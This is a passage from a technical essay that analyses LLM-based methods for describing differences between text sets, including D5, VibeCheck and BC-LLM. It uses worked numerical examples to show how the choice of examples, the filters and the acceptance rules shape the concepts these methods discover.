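A brief search found no experiment with 2025 or 2026 models that varies only the examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more thorough check, where a judge applies each hypothesis to every document in the two sets. This can't show which documents a proposer should read. Newer models can read hundreds of texts in one prompt, so choosing five good ones probably matters less than it did for GPT-3. It could still matter for behaviours that appear in only a few percent of responses.

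### The classifier's easiest difference

A classifier is most confident about texts with the features that best separate the two sets. Those may not be the features the user cares about.

The 2022 paper contains a good example, although Zhong and colleagues present it as a success. They compared spam with ordinary text messages, and the system generated the hypothesis that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". They then gave ten of their own messages about research, all with links, to a RoBERTa-Large model fine-tuned on the spam dataset. The model was 99% accurate on that dataset, but it classified all ten messages as spam. When they removed the links, it classified none of them as spam.

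The system uses the same kind of model to choose its examples, so messages with links were probably common in the confident 5%, which would have made the links easy for the proposer to notice. This helps someone looking for shortcuts in a dataset, but for someone who already knows about the links, the same examples could hide subtler differences in what the messages ask people to do. Length can also hide subtler differences. If people tend to prefer longer answers, a classifier may choose very long preferred answers and very short rejected ones, and the proposer will report the difference in length.

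Extreme examples can also make a difference look stronger or narrower than it is. Some of the system's descriptions fit this pattern:

| Human description | The system's description |
|---|---|
| "is offensive" | "is a Twitter hate-rant" |
| "is against environmentalist" | "is a denial of climate change science" |
| "describes a situation where people need shelter" | "is about earthquake" |

In each case the system may have described only a striking subset of the texts. But the paper doesn't show which pool these descriptions came from, and there are other explanations. For example, most of the texts about shelter may really have concerned earthquakes. Researchers also risk describing only a striking subset when they describe a sparse autoencoder's features from the texts that activate them most strongly.

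A narrower description can also be the better one. Several papers had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models could tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the objective sentences as plot summaries of films and the subjective ones as quotes from film reviews. In the 54-task test, the researchers rated similar descriptions as unrelated to the human ones. But when they checked the paper that introduced SUBJ, they found that the dataset consisted of review snippets and plot summaries. The system's description was more accurate than the usual one, and novel relative to it. This result doesn't show whether the choice of examples helped, because the system also had a tuned proposer and a verifier.

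### Random, extreme, paired and matched examples

Suppose models A and B have each answered the same 1,000 prompts. Of A's responses, 70% are long and 30% end with a question to the user, compared with 20% and 2% of B's. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that within each model, long and short responses are equally likely to end with a question. The developer already knows that A writes more and wants to find the other difference.

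The table shows what a prompt with five responses from each model would contain on average. The numbers are invented.

| How the program chooses examples | Long responses, A and B | Responses ending with a question, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.1 |
| Most confident 5%, classifier uses length and questions | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| Most confident 5%, classifier uses only length | 5 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.1 |
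| Pairs of responses to the same prompt | 3.5 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.1 |
| Pairs with the same prompt and similar length | 1.8 and 1.8 | 1.5 and 0.1 |

**Random examples** represent the sets fairly, but length is easier to notice than the question. Drawing many samples helps. Only about 16% of samples include the question in three or more A responses, but at least one of 30 samples almost certainly will. More samples help less with rare behaviours. If a behaviour appears in only 3.4% of A's responses, the chance that at least one of 30 samples includes it three or more times is about 1%.

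**Extreme examples** can solve this problem if the classifier is good. Suppose B never shows the rare behaviour, and the classifier has learned to recognise it. A's 34 responses with the behaviour would then be among the 50 the classifier is most confident about, and about 81% of samples from those 50 would contain at least three of the 34. However, the classifier needs enough examples to learn the behaviour. A classifier that relies only on length makes the length difference more obvious, but not the difference in how often responses end with a question. Even the better classifier in the table chooses A responses that are all long and all end with a question, so the prompt doesn't show that these are separate habits or that most of A's responses don't end with a question.

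**Same-prompt pairs**, in which both models answer the same prompt, remove differences in topic. Without pairing, if 40% of the prompts are about programming, one model will have at least two more programming answers than the other in about a third of random samples. A proposer could mistake this for a difference between the models. Pairing doesn't remove differences in length, because model A tends to write more whatever the prompt is.

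**Matched pairs** also hold the known confounder, length, roughly constant. About 380 of the 1,000 pairs contain either two long responses or two short ones. If the program uses only those, length can no longer distinguish the models, so it doesn't compete with the closing question as an explanation. But the question still appears in only 1.5 of the five A responses on average. To show the question more often, the program could train a classifier on the matched pairs and choose from the 5% it is most confident about. If the classifier had learned to use the question, A's response would end with one in all 19 of those pairs.

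Combining matching with a classifier looks like the best choice for this developer, but it has drawbacks. It discards 62% of the pairs, and the rest may be unusual. It can also remove a difference the developer wants to find. If A's responses are longer because A adds a worked example, matching on length will tend to select the responses without one. The developer also has to know about the confounder in advance.

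Better examples also don't change the final ranking. On random pairs, length has an accuracy of 0.75 and the question has 0.64, no matter how the proposer found them. A program that keeps only the top concept will still keep length. So the verifier should also use matched pairs, or the program should control for length when it ranks the hypotheses.

### Adding the user's goal

The 2023 successor, D5, includes a limited form of matching. The main text describes the examples as random, but according to an appendix, Zhong and colleagues kept the classifier and its three pools. They choose 25 texts, or fewer if the prompt would become too long, adding them one by one so that no single word becomes much more common in one group. With 25 texts, the limit is a difference of about six. This is meant to stop GPT-3 from reporting differences that a word count would find, such as more frequent use of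 "hey". It might also limit differences in length, since longer texts contain more of the common words, but the researchers don't report whether it does.

The main addition is the user's goal. The prompt explains where the texts came from, who is asking, and what they want to know. If someone comparing highly rated essays with poorly rated ones wanted to learn about writing style, "writes in first person" would be relevant but "argues for abortion" would not, even if it was true of more of the highly rated essays.

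To measure the effect of including the goal in the prompt, Zhong and colleagues took 100 problems with different goals and, for each problem, sampled two hypotheses with the goal and two without it. Three of the authors rated the relevance of the 400 hypotheses from 0 to 2, without knowing which prompts had included the goal. The average rating was 1.68 with the goal and 1.20 without it. The share of hypotheses rated fully relevant rose from 52% to 79%, and the share rated irrelevant fell from 32% to 12%.

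Adding the goal had a smaller effect on novelty, raising the average score from 0.97 to 1.24. Novelty was scored against what a person could come up with in about five minutes, knowing the goal but not the texts. For negative airline reviews, "contain more negative language" would score 0, a complaint about the crew would score 1, and a language barrier with the crew would score 2. By this standard, adding the goal made the concepts more specific as well as more relevant.

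However, the raters assumed that every hypothesis was true, so a proposer could score well on novelty by inventing a specific detail that appears in none of the reviews. The raters also agreed less about novelty (average kappa 0.37) than about relevance (0.56). When crowdworkers rather than the authors rated relevance, the difference shrank to 1.56 against 1.44, and the crowdworkers' ratings correlated only weakly with the authors' (0.10). GPT-4's ratings showed a larger difference, 1.49 against 1.12. The goal probably helps, but the size of the effect depends a lot on the rater.

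The goal also helped in the earlier test on synthetic texts, which comes closer to measuring whether discoveries are correct. That test can't show much about choosing examples, because 5% of each ten-text set is only half a text.

Neither test measured repetition. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers showed people and GPT-3 small groups of texts chosen for contrast. People wrote two to four valid hypotheses for each pair of groups, and GPT-3 wrote four to six. About a third of GPT-3's valid hypotheses were variations on another one. In nearly every collection of texts, GPT-3 also found something that the people had missed. The experiment didn't compare these texts with random examples, but evidently a proposer can describe the same difference twice even when the contrast is clear.

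On real data, the full system produced 3,296 discoveries. The researchers selected 21 for crowdworkers to check, and 13 passed. One was that reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. The difference was 38 percentage points based on the automatic validator's judgments and 16 based on the crowdworkers'. The automatic figure was higher for all 13 discoveries, so even a concept that passes verification may be less common than the verifier's results indicate.

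### Sentences for which a model predicts the brain badly

A program can also rank examples by a model's error instead of a classifier's confidence. VibeCheck does a simple version of this when it proposes new concepts from misclassified pairs. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used prediction error to look for what a language model misses when it processes a story.

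The researchers had magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of people reading two chapters of a Harry Potter book one word at a time. MEG measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. For each word, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL the preceding 19 words as context and took the model's internal representation from its seventh layer. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the brain response from this representation. The error for each word was the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual responses.

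Next, they averaged the errors over each sentence and formed two sets, the 100 sentences with the worst predictions and 100 with good ones. GPT-3 proposed how the sets differed, and a fine-tuned model checked its hypotheses with the method from D5. These were among the ten highest-ranked, in paraphrase:

| The badly predicted sentences more often … | Validity (difference between the sets) | p-value |
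|---|---|---|
| are emotionally intense | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| have complicated grammar or structure | 0.250 | 0.015 |
| describe things in emotional terms | 0.238 | 0.008 |
| show characters acting on their surroundings | 0.188 | 0.059 |
| are built in a complicated way | 0.175 | 0.081 |

Zhou and colleagues summarise the list as two themes, social and emotional intelligence and physical common sense. But several of the hypotheses are near-duplicates, and sentence complexity, which had the joint highest validity, appears twice without becoming a theme. Complex sentences also tend to be longer, and the researchers don't report matching the two sets on length. Averaging the error over the words keeps long sentences from automatically having larger errors, but an average over a few words varies more, so very short sentences could still be overrepresented in both sets.

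The results were weaker for a second dataset, in which one person listened to six personal stories. Emotional language appeared in the list again, but the only hypothesis in the top ten with a p-value below 0.05 was that the badly predicted sentences contain "elements of fiction or exaggeration". When the researchers used the Harry Potter recordings with Llama-2, a newer model, the hypotheses were mostly about physical actions and objects, and emotion was largely absent.

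A test with ten human judges raises further doubt. The judges compared badly predicted sentences with well-predicted ones and chose which fitted a hypothesis better. For the ten highest-ranked hypotheses, they chose the badly predicted sentence in 53% of trials and the well-predicted one in 30%, a separability score of 0.24. For the ten lowest-ranked, the shares were 49% and 28%, and the score was 0.20. The answers for the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.024), but mostly because the judges answered "equally true" more often for the low-ranked hypotheses.

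Surprisingly, the lowest-ranked hypotheses did almost as well. GPT-3 had written all of them to describe the badly predicted sentences, so some may have been true even though the automatic check ranked them low. Those sentences may also have contained more content, so that almost any description fitted them better. Repeating the comparison with sentences of equal length would help distinguish these explanations.

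The goal in the prompt may also have influenced the answers. The prompt described the first group as sentences to which language models and humans respond differently. One of GPT-3's hypotheses was that these sentences are emotionally charged, "making it challenging for language models to accurately interpret the intended tone". The sentences alone could not show that language models have this difficulty, and GPT-3 could have guessed it without reading them, just as the models in HypoBench guessed the usual rules for college admission.

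Zhou and colleagues also tested the two themes by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on questions about social situations and, separately, on questions about everyday physical tasks, then predicting the brain responses again. Both fine-tuned models predicted the responses better than the original on most recording channels during the period when the brain processes a word's meaning. The socially tuned model improved more on words about emotions and social interaction than on other words between 200 and 275 milliseconds after the word appeared. It did not improve significantly more on words about physical things. The physically tuned model improved more on physical words between 150 and 225 milliseconds. Outside the language-processing period, however, it did worse than the original on almost all channels.

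These results are better evidence for the two themes than the ranked list is, because the researchers changed what the model had learned and measured the effect on new predictions. They did not run the same test for sentence complexity, so it could be just as important. They also did not compare the 100 worst-predicted sentences with a random selection, so it is unclear whether GPT-3 would have suggested emotion without the extreme examples.

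## Proposing again from misclassified examples: VibeCheck

VibeCheck (Dunlap et al., 2024) also chooses examples by prediction error, like the study of brain recordings, but it uses the errors made by its own concepts. It uses the concepts it has already found to predict which of two models wrote each response, then shows misclassified pairs of responses to the proposer.

### From batches of five pairs to ten axes

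VibeCheck writes each concept as an axis with a low and a high end, for instance from "formal" to "friendly". These are the steps of the first round, with the settings for Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models:

1. **Propose.** The program draws 20 random response pairs and splits them into batches of five. GPT-4o reads one batch at a time and lists specific, mutually exclusive axes on which the two models differ, usually five to ten per batch.
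2. **Summarize.** The program clusters the axes by numerical representations of their wording, and GPT-4o removes those with similar meanings. If more than ten remain, GPT-4o reduces them to ten. The aim is to keep the axes that appear most often.
3. **Score.** Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, decide which response in each pair is higher on each axis. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, and its verdict counts as 0 if it depends on the order. The program averages the two verdicts and rounds halves away from zero, so one judge's verdict is enough if the other is neutral.
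4. **Filter.** The program removes axes with a Cohen's kappa below 0.2 or a separability score below 0.05.

GPT-4o reads each batch in a separate call, so two batches can produce the same axis despite the instruction to keep axes mutually exclusive. The summary step has to remove these repeats. It also favours broad concepts, because "more detailed" will probably come up in all four batches, while a rarer difference may come up in only one.

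### What the two filters remove

The formula for Cohen's kappa is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each gave every answer as often as they do now, but at random. Suppose each judge says that A's response is "more helpful" in 85 of 100 pairs and B's in 15, and the judges agree on 78 pairs. Random answers in the same proportions would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs, so kappa is only 0.14 despite the high raw agreement, and VibeCheck would remove the concept. For "ends with a question to the user", suppose each judge chooses A in 30 of 100 pairs, B in 2 and neither in 68, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is about 55%, so kappa is 0.78.

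A low kappa can also mean that the judges are bad at applying a clear description. When VibeCheck compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the axis with the lowest kappa in the final top ten (0.32) was the use of personal pronouns such as "I" and "you", which a program could count exactly. Humour, which sounds more subjective, had a kappa of 0.62. The judges also agreed more on a predefined list of generic axes (average kappa 0.51) than on the axes VibeCheck found (0.46), so the filter can remove confusing descriptions but doesn't favour specific ones.

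The separability threshold is low enough that a concept can pass by chance on a small dataset. A concept that applies to every pair and favours neither model would pass about 15% of the time on 839 pairs, the size of the full training set for Chatbot Arena, and about 35% of the time on the 346 training pairs with science and programming prompts. These figures assume that the threshold ignores the sign of the score, which it presumably does, since the final lists include negative scores. A concept that applies to fewer pairs has a less variable score, so it is less likely to pass by chance.

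### What changes in later rounds

After the first round, VibeCheck fits a logistic regression that predicts from the scores which model wrote each response. If the regression misclassifies more than 20 pairs, another round begins. VibeCheck prompts GPT-4o with misclassified pairs, again in batches of five, and the current axes, to find differences that those axes don't capture. It then summarizes, scores and filters the new axes and adds those that pass to the list.

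The earlier example with 100 response pairs shows why this could help. Suppose "longer" is the only concept so far. It points to the right model in 72 pairs, the wrong one in 12, and neither in the other 16. If the program guesses on those 16, it misclassifies about 20 pairs. Model A ends with a question in 12 of the 28 pairs in which its response isn't longer, so such a question should appear in about 43% of the misclassified pairs, compared with 30% of all pairs. The chance that at least three pairs in a batch of five contain one rises from 16% to 37%.

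But the misclassified pairs are misleading about length. B's response is longer in 12 of the 20, and A's is longer in none. A proposer given only these pairs could easily report that B writes more, which is the opposite of the truth. That claim could also pass the filters, because "shorter" separates the full set as well as "longer" does. This is a good reason to tell the proposer which concepts to leave out when using misclassified pairs.

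VibeCheck allows some overlap by prompting the model for axes that are either completely different from the existing ones or more fine-grained. For example, the prompt gives "use of exclamation points" as a possible new axis if "enthusiasm" is already on the list. This should make the concepts more specific, and it avoids the problem with stricter rules that reject any concept a broader one already covers.

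Despite the instruction, Dunlap and colleagues found that new axes were often redundant with existing ones, so they added a step in which GPT-4o removes duplicates from the combined list. They don't say how often this happened, but it is fairly direct evidence that telling a proposer what to avoid doesn't reliably work.

### Results on Chatbot Arena

Dunlap and colleagues used 839 pairs for discovery and another 839 for testing. In each pair, one response came from Llama-3-70B and the other from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. They fitted one regression to identify the model and another to predict which response the user preferred, and kept VibeCheck's ten best axes for both. For comparison, they had GPT-4o list ten common differences between language models, such as formality, humour and conciseness, without giving it any of the responses.

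| Prompts | Concepts | Model identified | Preference predicted | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | VibeCheck, one round | 68.68% | 60.00% | 0.42 |
| | VibeCheck, three rounds | 80.34% | 59.34% | 0.46 |
| | Predefined list | 72.10% | 61.11% | 0.51 |
| Science and programming | VibeCheck, one round | 65.20% | 55.99% | 0.44 |
| | VibeCheck, three rounds | 68.71% | 57.31% | 0.45 |
| | Predefined list | 65.94% | 58.38% | 0.45 |
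| Writing and chat | VibeCheck, one round | 74.09% | 60.58% | 0.51 |
| | VibeCheck, three rounds | 77.19% | 62.04% | 0.49 |
| | Predefined list | 75.00% | 59.49% | 0.52 |

After one round, VibeCheck identified the model less often than the predefined list did in all three comparisons. The gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but reading 20 random pairs evidently gave GPT-4o no clear advantage over listing the usual differences from memory.

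After three rounds, accuracy on all prompts was 11.66 percentage points higher than after one, and 8.24 points higher than with the list. These differences are too large to be sampling error in the test pairs. The gains within the two subsets were only 3.5 and 3.1 points (about 12 of 347 pairs and 9 of 277) and could be due to chance. It isn't clear why the full set gained so much more.

The later rounds didn't clearly improve preference prediction. In their introduction, Dunlap and colleagues write that VibeCheck outperforms the list at this, with 61% accuracy, but their results table has 59.34% for VibeCheck and 61.11% for the list. With 839 test pairs, the standard error of each figure is about 1.7 points, so neither method has a clear advantage. This isn't surprising, since the later rounds select pairs in which the concepts misidentify the *model*. A developer who wants to explain preferences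 could instead select pairs in which the concepts predict the wrong preference.

On a rough reading, five of the final ten concepts have no close counterpart on the predefined list: bold or italic text, formatting, the number of examples, personal pronouns, and comments on ethics. The other five (tone, interactivity, humour, humility and formality) resemble entries on the list. Several of the new concepts are also fairly specific. For example, the pronoun concept covers "I", "we" and "you", which Llama used about three times as often as the other models. But the published list doesn't show which round each concept came from, so the specific ones may have come from the first round.

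Accuracy also depends heavily on which models VibeCheck compares. After one round, it identified the model in 97.09% of pairs for solutions to maths problems and 99.13% for image captions, which left too few misclassified pairs to start a second round. For news summaries, accuracy was only 71.29% after three rounds.

### What caused the gain

Running three rounds instead of one changes at least four things. The proposer reads 60 pairs instead of 20, the additional 40 are misclassified pairs, and the prompt lists the axes to avoid. The program also has more candidates to choose from, since it scores up to ten axes per round and keeps the best ten overall. It chooses them with least-angle regression, which adds predictors one at a time according to how strongly they correlate with what remains unexplained.

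Choosing ten concepts from 30 candidates could raise accuracy even if all 30 came from random pairs. Neither the comparison of one round with three nor the comparison with the predefined list can separate this effect from that of the misclassified pairs. The 80.34% shows that the whole procedure improves with more rounds, but not that the misclassified pairs produce new concepts.

A developer could separate the causes by running the later rounds in four versions:

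| | Prompt doesn't mention known axes | Prompt lists known axes to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| **Random pairs** | More examples only | Effect of the instruction |
| **Misclassified pairs** | Effect of choosing residuals | VibeCheck's method |

All four versions would read 60 pairs and choose ten concepts from the same number of candidates. The developer should also count the distinct concepts in each version, because accuracy can rise even if that number doesn't. Each version would need several runs. Dunlap and colleagues note that repeated runs of VibeCheck give different axes, so a difference of a few points between two single runs could be luck.

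Other research on learning from mistakes is not very encouraging. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2024) compared three ways of proposing hypotheses for five classification tasks, including finding unhealthy comments, funny Reddit posts and truthful hotel reviews. The simplest was to give GPT-4o 30 labelled examples in one prompt. The second was to repeatedly show it the best hypotheses so far, with their rankings, and ask for better ones. The third was HypoGeniC, the error-driven method from HypoBench, which used 50 examples.

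| Method | Accuracy of five hypotheses together | Accuracy of the best hypothesis | Novelty, rated 1 to 5 by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 65.7% | 68.6% | 2.40 |
| Refinement by ranking | 68.5% | 70.2% | 2.60 |
| HypoGeniC | 65.2% | 67.2% | 2.36 |

The figures are averages over the five tasks. HypoGeniC did no better than a single prompt, although it had more examples. Its novelty rating was also no higher, unlike in HypoBench, but the ratings varied a lot.

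Liu, Yu and He also ran the methods without showing GPT-4o any examples. With a single prompt, the five hypotheses together reached 66.3%, slightly more than with examples. On familiar tasks like these, GPT-4o seems to get most of its hypotheses from what it learned in training. This may also be why VibeCheck's first round did no better than a list written from memory.

However, HypoGeniC keeps the hypotheses with the highest individual scores, so it can drop one that explains only the difficult cases. VibeCheck adds new concepts to the old ones and fits them all jointly, so a concept gets credit for helping where the others fail. VibeCheck's later rounds may therefore still be useful, although the HypoGeniC result shows that misclassified examples don't automatically lead to better hypotheses.

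### Three concepts for one human finding

Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's concepts with differences that people had found. Guo and colleagues (2023) had recruited 200 annotators to read human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, which led to a list of ten differences. Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on this dataset for three rounds, with 40 pairs per round.

Its top ten concepts matched eight of the ten human findings. Among other things, it found that ChatGPT is more formal, shows less emotion and gives fewer references. But this comparison also produced three near-identical findings about length, which all matched the same human finding, that ChatGPT's answers are longer and more detailed. In the paper's summary, ChatGPT's responses are "longer, more informative", "more thorough & detailed" and "more comprehensive".

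The repetition is even clearer in the full descriptions in the appendix. "Conciseness" runs from long explanations to short ones, and "Response Length" runs from short responses to long ones, so they are the same axis with the ends swapped. One of them may have come from misclassified pairs, in which the usual difference in length would have been reversed, but the paper doesn't show this.

These duplicates survived the summary in each round, the instruction to avoid known axes, and the additional removal of duplicates. The kappa filter couldn't catch them, because judges can agree on how to score each of two versions of the same concept. One of the summary prompts asks GPT-4o whether responses that score high on one axis would almost always score high on another. GPT-4o has to guess from the descriptions, but the correlation between the judges' scores on the two axes would show it. A strongly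 negative correlation would reveal two axes that run in opposite directions.

According to Dunlap and colleagues, VibeCheck missed two human findings:

- ChatGPT sometimes fabricates facts.
- ChatGPT sticks to the literal question, while people shift to other topics and pick up on hidden meanings.

VibeCheck suggests that GPT-4o missed these because both are weaknesses of GPT models. That is plausible for fabrication, since a proposer that doesn't know a legal provision is invented can't report that it is, however many rounds it gets. It is less clear that GPT-4o missed the other, because the appendix includes an axis from "focuses strictly on the topic" to "provides additional irrelevant context", which covers at least part of the human finding.

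Other matches are generous. Dunlap and colleagues match disclaimers about the limits of advice with the finding that ChatGPT refuses to answer questions outside its knowledge. A stricter reader would probably count fewer than eight matches, but might give VibeCheck partial credit for the axis about staying on topic.

### When the remaining examples are mostly noise

A pair can be misclassified because the current concepts miss a real difference, because the judges made a mistake, or because the two responses barely differ. As the list of concepts improves, missed differences should become rarer among the misclassified pairs, while the judges' mistakes remain.

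Suppose A's response is longer in 90% of pairs, and the judges get length wrong in a random 10%. The concept "longer" then misclassifies 18% of pairs. Half of these are real exceptions, where A's response isn't longer, and half are mistakes, where it is longer but the judges said otherwise. If later concepts resolve two-thirds of the real exceptions and none of the mistakes, three-quarters of the remaining misclassified pairs will be mistakes.

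This can produce redundant concepts. In a pair that the judges got wrong, A's response may be longer, but the prompt excludes "longer", so the proposer may suggest "more thorough" instead. The judges then score the same property again under a new wording, and if they make different mistakes this time, accuracy can improve without any new concept.

The judges in VibeCheck sometimes make mistakes. In one example, a user asked which way the parabola x = ay² opens when a is negative. GPT-4 correctly answered left and Llama answered down, but GPT-4o-mini judged Llama's answer to be more technically accurate. Another user asked whether a medical journal was fully open access or also sold subscriptions. The right answer depended on when the user asked, and the judges' information could be out of date. Newer judges would presumably make fewer mistakes in maths, but their information could still be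 outdated.

Concepts may also reflect accidental patterns in the last few batches. Scoring each concept on the full set should remove most of these, but testing on unseen pairs would be safer because the separability threshold lets some through in small datasets.

Dunlap and colleagues found that after three to five rounds, VibeCheck stopped finding axes that significantly reduced the error in identifying the model. This helps in deciding when to stop, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. On Chatbot Arena, about one test pair in five was still misclassified after three rounds. A classifier trained directly on the responses could roughly indicate how much is left to find. If it identified the model in 95% of test pairs, the texts would contain differences that the concepts don't capture. If it also reached only about 80%, the remaining pairs would probably be mostly noise.

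### Later systems that read more examples instead

The descriptions of three 2026 systems that compare models' responses don't mention any rounds of proposing from misclassified examples, though other recent systems may use them. Pope and colleagues ask for one hypothesis per group of prompts and then test it statistically. Kempf and colleagues' pipeline, inspired by VibeCheck, uses a language model to list the differences in each response pair, clusters those differences, and uses a language model to summarize each cluster as a hypothesis. The pipeline reads all the response pairs for 1,000 prompts, so it doesn't depend on a small sample to reveal a rare difference. By comparison, VibeCheck's three rounds on Chatbot Arena read at most 60 of the 839 training pairs. Clustering can still hide a rare difference by merging it with a more common one.

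The third system is the closest to VibeCheck. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) studied why AI judges and developers prefer different code. They adapted VibeCheck's prompts and kept its batches of five, but used the additional rounds only to read more samples. GPT-4o processed 90 pairs, 30 in each of three passes. This resembles the version with random pairs in the test proposed above, but they didn't run a version with misclassified pairs, so their study can't show whether using those would have made a difference.

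VibeCheck instructs GPT-4o to avoid generic concepts such as "clarity", "conciseness" and "formality", rather than concepts already found. This can help from the first batch, when there are no earlier findings to exclude. In the summary prompt, VibeCheck also instructs GPT-4o to keep unusual or task-specific axes separate, which should counteract the bias towards broad concepts.

The final lists still contained "Explicitness and Clarity", though this may not have come from the proposer, because Mittal and colleagues combined the proposer's concepts with criteria from three engineers who had reviewed 30 samples from each dataset. Across the three kinds of coding task, 11 of the 16 recurring themes corresponded closely to standard software engineering criteria, such as correct syntax and robustness. The concepts were mostly familiar, but how people and models weighted them was less familiar.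 In chat, for example, the AI judges preferred longer explanations of code, while the human users preferred shorter ones.

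## Replacing one concept at a time: BC-LLM

If a proposer reads only misclassified examples, a vague concept added to the list early can keep it from finding a more specific one. As an invented example, suppose models A and B have each written 50 responses, and the first concept on the list is "engages the user". It applies to 42 of A's responses and 27 of B's. These include every response that ends with a question to the user, 15 from A and 1 from B. A program that attributes every engaging response to A and the rest to B misclassifies 35 responses: the 8 from A that aren't engaging and the 27 from B that are. Only one of those 35 ends with a question, and B wrote it, so the proposer is unlikely to suggest ending with a question as a sign of A.

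Removing weak concepts at the end, as VibeCheck does by keeping the ten best, doesn't solve this, because the program can't choose a concept that the proposer never suggested. BC-LLM, the system in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024), removes a concept before asking for a new one. It would drop "engages the user", which leaves A's 15 closing questions unexplained again.

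### Predicting a label only from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a label in two steps. A verifier first answers a fixed number of questions about the text, such as "Does the response end with a question to the user?" A simple formula then predicts the label from the answers and nothing else. With K concepts, BC-LLM uses logistic regression:

probability of the label = σ(θ₀ + θ₁ × answer 1 + … + θ_K × answer K)

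Each answer is usually 1 or 0, the θs are coefficients, and σ converts the sum into a probability.

Some concept bottleneck models score each concept by degree of similarity instead of yes or no. Feng and colleagues object that such scores can leak information. For the concept "gray breast", a model might return 0.2 because the bird's breast is blue or its head is gray. That score can improve the prediction even though the bird doesn't have a gray breast. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of image classifiers built on such scores, in which a large enough set of random words gave about the same accuracy as meaningful concepts. High accuracy therefore supports a concept only if the verifier's answers match the concept's description.

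### From key phrases to a replacement

At the start, a language model lists short phrases that describe each text, along with synonyms and generalisations. A regression picks out the phrases that best predict the label, and the language model turns them into K initial concepts. The program then goes through the concepts one by one and tries to replace each:

1. **Drop.** The program removes one concept and randomly selects half of the texts for making proposals. It keeps the other half for testing them.
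2. **Find what is unexplained.** A regression predicts the label from the remaining concepts and all the key phrases. A penalty shrinks the coefficients of the phrases but not those of the concepts, so a phrase gets a large coefficient mainly when it predicts something the concepts don't.
3. **Propose.** The language model reads the top phrases and the remaining concepts, and suggests ten replacements. It also gives each one a probability.
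4. **Label.** The verifier answers all ten questions about a text in a single call, and does this for every text.
5. **Accept or reject.** The program picks one candidate and decides whether it replaces the old concept.

The second step lets the proposer draw on hundreds of texts without reading them, but it gets only the information kept in the phrases. The example prompts limit phrases to two words, so a phrase could be "asks question", which might leave out that the question comes at the end.

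The prompt for new concepts also excludes questions to which the answer is almost always yes ("being sick", for hospital patients) and questions without a clear answer ("experiencing difficulty", which could be financial or physical). It excludes combinations such as "stomach pain or being female", and any concept likely to agree or disagree with an existing one on more than 95% of texts. As in VibeCheck, the language model has to use the concepts' descriptions to guess how often they agree.

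### The acceptance rule

BC-LLM adapts Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution. The general rule is:

acceptance probability = min(1, [P(new) × Q(old)] / [P(old) × Q(new)])

P is the probability of a concept given all the data and the other concepts, and Q is the probability that the proposer suggests it. The Q terms keep concepts from being overrepresented just because the proposer suggests them often.

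Feng and colleagues treat Q as the probability that a concept deserves given the first half of the data. If that is right, P is proportional to Q × L, where L is the probability that the model assigns to the labels in the second half after learning from the first. The Qs cancel, which leaves:

acceptance probability = min(1, L(new) / L(old))

Splitting the data between proposing and checking concepts is a compromise. A proposer given no data would suggest many irrelevant concepts, and the program would waste time rejecting them. If the proposer were given all the data, none would be left for checking its suggestions, and the rule would accept every one. According to Feng and colleagues, giving the proposer less data tends to make its suggestions more varied but less relevant. They use half of the data for each step.

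In the example, suppose the 100 responses are the testing half, and the remaining concepts don't help to tell them apart. Suppose also that the model has learned the right rates from the first half. "Ends with a question" applies to 16 responses, of which 15 are from A, so the model gives each of them a 15/16 chance of being from A. It gives the other 84 a chance of 35/84. Adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of the correct labels gives the log-likelihood, log L:

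| Concept | Applies to A | Applies to B | Difference in shares | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "engages the user" | 42 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 0.30 | −63.9 |
| "contains a question" | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.30 | −63.0 |
| "ends with a question to the user" | 15 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.28 | −60.8 |

If the program has dropped "engages the user" and is considering "ends with a question to the user", the ratio is e^(63.9 − 60.8), or about 22, so it accepts the replacement. A ranking by difference in shares would have kept the vague concept, "engages the user". The likelihood is higher with the question concept because that concept is nearly always right when it applies.

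The program can also accept a worse concept, because it is designed to sample plausible lists of concepts instead of returning only the best one. If "contains a question" later comes up as a replacement for "ends with a question to the user", the program accepts it with a probability of about 11%. The full calculation also averages over possible coefficients, which would change these numbers somewhat.

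With ten candidates, the program first draws one with a probability proportional to Q × L. If the proposer gave the two question concepts the same Q and there were no other candidates, it would draw "ends with a question to the user" about 90% of the time. The acceptance rule then becomes:

min(1, [Q(old) × sum of Q × L for all candidates] / [Q(drawn) × sum of Q × L for the old concept and the candidates not drawn])

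This reduces to L(new) / L(old) when there is a single candidate. With several candidates, the Qs don't cancel, so the result depends partly on probabilities that a language model made up for its own suggestions.

### Birds, simulated patients and hospital readmissions

The first experiment used photographs of 200 bird species, divided into 37 tasks. In each task, the model had to distinguish the species within one family, using four to ten concepts. Feng and colleagues didn't tell the proposer that the labels were species, so it couldn't recall how experts tell the birds apart.

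| Method | Accuracy with GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy with Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 66.5% |
| Propose once from key phrases | 64.0% | 58.3% |
| Add concepts from badly predicted images | 53.8% | 64.0% |
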